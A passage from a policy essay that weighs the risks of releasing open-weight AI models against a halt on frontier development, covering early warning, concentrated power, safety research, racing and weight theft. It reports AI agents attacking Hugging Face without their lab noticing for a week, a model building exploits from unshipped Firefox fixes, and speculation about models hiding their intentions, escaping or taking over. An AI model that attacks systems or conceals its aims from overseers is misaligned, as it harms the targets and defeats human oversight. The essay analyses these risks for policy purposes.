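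Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Barry's estimate also suggests that GLM-5.3 had not caught up with Mythos Preview. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) were already discussing GLM-5.3 in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* on 21 August, and Mythos Preview had not been announced six or seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 could still have acquired the particular ability that worried Anthropic, in which case defenders had less than five months' head start.

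That time was useful, but finding a vulnerability protects no one until the repair reaches users. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from repairs that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

A warning about hacking is easier to act on than a warning about loss of control, because defenders can look for weak software and repair it. Suppose a closed lab announced that its new model could automate most AI research, and that open models would probably match it within six months. Governments would need to stop the next open release, in China as well as the United States, or restrict what people did with it afterwards. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that model locking would take one to five years to develop, and six months is very little time to negotiate a treaty.

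The lab would also have to notice the danger. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The attack had ended a week earlier, and Hugging Face had disclosed it four days earlier. A capable model that hid its intentions would be harder to catch than those 700 agents, whose messages were on record.

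A lab that noticed a danger might not say so clearly. It could lose customers by disclosing the problem, and researchers have no agreed standard for when a model's behaviour amounts to a serious risk of losing control. One lab could call a behaviour an alarming escape attempt while another called the same behaviour a quirk of the test. Even a clear warning would not bind other developers, and the capability would still become publicly available if a single company kept publishing weights.

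Governments reacted to the Hugging Face attack, but not in a way that would restrain open models. In the notes Mowshowitz reprints, a reporter asked Altman whether the attack had come up in his meetings, and he answered "not really". Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the attack when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large companies to be able to shut a model down or cut off its customers. Mowshowitz supports the bill and notes that it exempts open-weight models, which cannot have a kill switch. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models for hacking risk also leaves out open-weight models.

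Early warning is therefore a reason to expect some preparation, especially against threats defenders already understand, but a much weaker reason to expect governments to stop a dangerous open release in time.

### Concentrated power

Howard, who co-founded the AI education and research group fast.ai, was responding to a 2023 proposal to license the development of frontier models. He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as nobody can guarantee that about a computer. He concludes that regulators who insist on safety will give most people only a restricted service and leave the full model to the company that made it.

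People with the full model can fine-tune it, study its internals and use it to build the next one, so their advantage grows. Others who want power then have a reason to train their own model, steal one, or get a job at a company or government office that controls access. Howard thinks this could make a few groups more powerful than any state. The licensing board might become the most powerful body in the world.

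He would instead regulate harmful uses, require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and protect places such as chemical laboratories. He expects that broad access would help defenders, because most people would use powerful models to create and protect.

Hugging Face's defence supports part of this reply, because it relied on the open GLM-5.2 after closed models had blocked some of the work. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, told The Next Web that this was overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

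Mowshowitz gives Howard a different answer. He thinks that if anyone could download a model that posed the kind of threat only states pose now, governments would respond with surveillance and tight control. Keeping such a model private from the start would leave people freer. Howard also fears a surveillance state, but he expects it to come from trying to restrict models, since he argues that effective limits on training would require governments to monitor personal computers.

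Howard's argument works better against licensing than against a halt. Under licensing, the leading companies could keep building stronger models while others struggled to enter the market. A halt would stop the leaders too, so they could not extend their lead through larger training runs.

A halt with a release limit would, however, preserve the advantage closed labs already had. If one had begun in December 2026, the owner of Claude Fable 5.2 might have had the world's best model for as long as the halt lasted, because no competitor could have trained a better one. Customers could still choose among several closed companies and use older open models. Governments could also require companies to sell access on equal terms, as many do with electricity networks. That would limit abuse by the companies but give more power to governments, which Howard also distrusts.

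### Safety research and the estimate of 100,000 deaths

Open weights also help people outside the companies study AI safety, partly by letting them examine a model's internal calculations. AISI says some safety research, including work by its own Model Transparency team, requires this access.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, weighs that benefit against misuse in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025). He considers models that can significantly help people with only basic technical training make biological weapons. He estimates that releasing such models with open weights would kill about 100,000 more people a year on average than keeping them behind good safeguards, though he calls the figure very uncertain.

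Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. He thinks open models would raise the yearly chance of one by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. A rise of 0.1 points would mean an average of 30,000 deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the rise would have to be about 0.33 points, or some of the pandemics would have to be much worse than COVID-19.

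Greenblatt nevertheless thinks that releasing models at this level would probably do more good than harm. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, through takeover and other causes. That is about 1.6 billion of the 8 billion people alive. Open weights would have to reduce that total by only one part in 16,000 to make up for a year of misuse. He believes they would do so by helping outside safety researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do.

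The same arithmetic makes Greenblatt's conclusion fragile. If open weights raised the risk of takeover by an equally small amount, they would add to the deaths from misuse instead of offsetting them. His conclusion therefore depends on an effect too small for anyone to measure. He recognises that outsiders might use open models to advance general capabilities, which he thinks is probably bad, and he does not campaign for open release. He also thinks people worried about takeover should not campaign against it at this level, partly because of the political downsides.

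A commenter on the post doubted the benefit to research, writing that safety researchers had barely used the full DeepSeek-R1 and V3 models and had mostly worked with versions of 8 or 32 billion weights. If that is typical, publishing small models would bring most of the benefit. Other commenters replied that researchers also used 70-billion-weight models and would move to larger ones as their tools improved.

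Companies could also give researchers deep access to a closed model without releasing its weights. Mowshowitz thinks this can be a better trade-off, provided the company does not hand out copies as Meta did with LLaMA. Greenblatt agrees that better access for safety researchers would make open weights much less valuable.

But he thinks open weights will probably become harmful once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 1.5 times, or can copy themselves to new machines and adapt there without help. A halt is largely meant to prevent the first ability from spreading, so he disagrees with halt advocates mostly about timing. He expects companies and governments to stop publishing weights by then, but admits that they might underestimate a model. Testing on release day would also miss latent capabilities.

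### Racing between companies and countries

Open releases could also push closed labs to move faster, because a company whose customers can switch to a nearly equal open model has a reason to release something better soon. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic's yearly revenue above $65 billion. K3 costs about a third as much to use as Claude Fable 5, according to an analysis by RedMonk summarised in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.

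But open models could also slow the leaders down. Greenblatt speculates that they might reduce the largest companies' revenue, and so their money for new models. The effect on prices is easier to see. DeepSeek and MiniMax cut their prices when Nvidia and the American start-up Reflection released open models for businesses in the autumn of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. The cuts are evidence of a price war, but they do not show whether anyone trained a stronger model sooner because of it.

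The signs of racing are stronger between countries. RedMonk describes open weights as part of China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The Chinese government supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, partly through a state fund of about $8 billion. Less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House hinted that it might bar American companies from using Chinese models. The US commerce secretary also met several labs to discuss helping American open models catch up with China's, according to a post that Mowshowitz quotes.

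None of this proves that open releases have sped up AI progress, since governments were already competing over chips and closed models. But if each country answers the other's open models with stronger ones of its own, outsiders will have better models when any halt begins. Both governments would also have more to give up in negotiating a release limit.

### The reply before and during a halt

Before a halt, the reply is strong. Closed labs push into unknown territory first, and open models follow some months behind. A limit on open weights would not stop a closed lab from building a system that its own staff could not control.

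Suppose, using invented numbers, that new closed models add nine units of risk in a typical year and new open models add one. A release limit that worked perfectly would remove a tenth of the new risk, while a halt that bound the closed labs would remove nine tenths. Someone with enough influence to secure only one of these should choose the halt.

The case for limiting release before a halt therefore depends on how likely a halt is. In the earlier worked example, keeping the best public model ten times smaller gained about two years. At a 10% chance of a halt, the expected gain would be only about ten weeks. The limit would reduce research and concentrate power whether or not the halt came. At a 50% chance, the expected gain would be a year, and the limit would look much more attractive.

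Once a halt began, the nine units would disappear and open models would account for all the new risk that remained. They would be no more dangerous than before, and the total risk would be far lower. But regulators would already have dealt with the larger problem, so the argument that they should deal with it first would no longer apply.

The closed labs' lead would also change. A lag measured in days would become misleading, because if nobody released anything it would grow by a day every day, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's did in November. The gap in ability would stay the same or shrink. If closed models stood still while outsiders improved open ones, then

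months to close the gap = lag when the halt began ÷ relative speed

Here the relative speed is how fast outsiders improve open models, as a share of the closed frontier's pace before the halt.

| Lag when the halt began | At half the old pace | At a quarter | At a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 months | 8 months | 20 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 16 months | 40 months |
| 7 months | 14 months | 28 months | 70 months |

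If gains after release stopped early, outsiders might never close the gap. The gap would also last longer if the closed labs could improve their own models within the rules, for example with better scaffolding.

Until outsiders caught up, closed models would provide better warning than they do now. Researchers could spend months or years studying a closed model that no longer changed to learn what open models might do at the same level, and governments would have more time to act on the findings. Once outsiders did catch up, the warning would end, because no closed lab would have a stronger model to study. Whoever next improved an open model could be the first to see a new ability, with no duty to report it and perhaps no idea what to look for.

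The closed labs would still pose other dangers because they would have the chips, the staff and the best starting point for secret training. But inspectors could watch a few large companies much more easily than thousands of outsiders.

Closed labs would also hold weights worth stealing. Before a halt, a thief who published a closed model with a four-month lead would give the public something it would probably have had four months later. If outsiders improved open models at a quarter of the old pace during a halt, the same theft would save them 16 months and immediately end the warning period. An unreleased model would be worth even more, because its lead over public models would be longer than the published figures suggest.

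Howard lists blackmail, bribery and deception among the ways to get hold of weights, and a long halt would give thieves years to try them. A company that was losing money and legally barred from building a better model might also choose to release its weights to hurt a rival or sell another product, unless the halt banned publication. Even if closed labs are the main source of risk before a halt, regulators would still have to guard the models those labs had already built.
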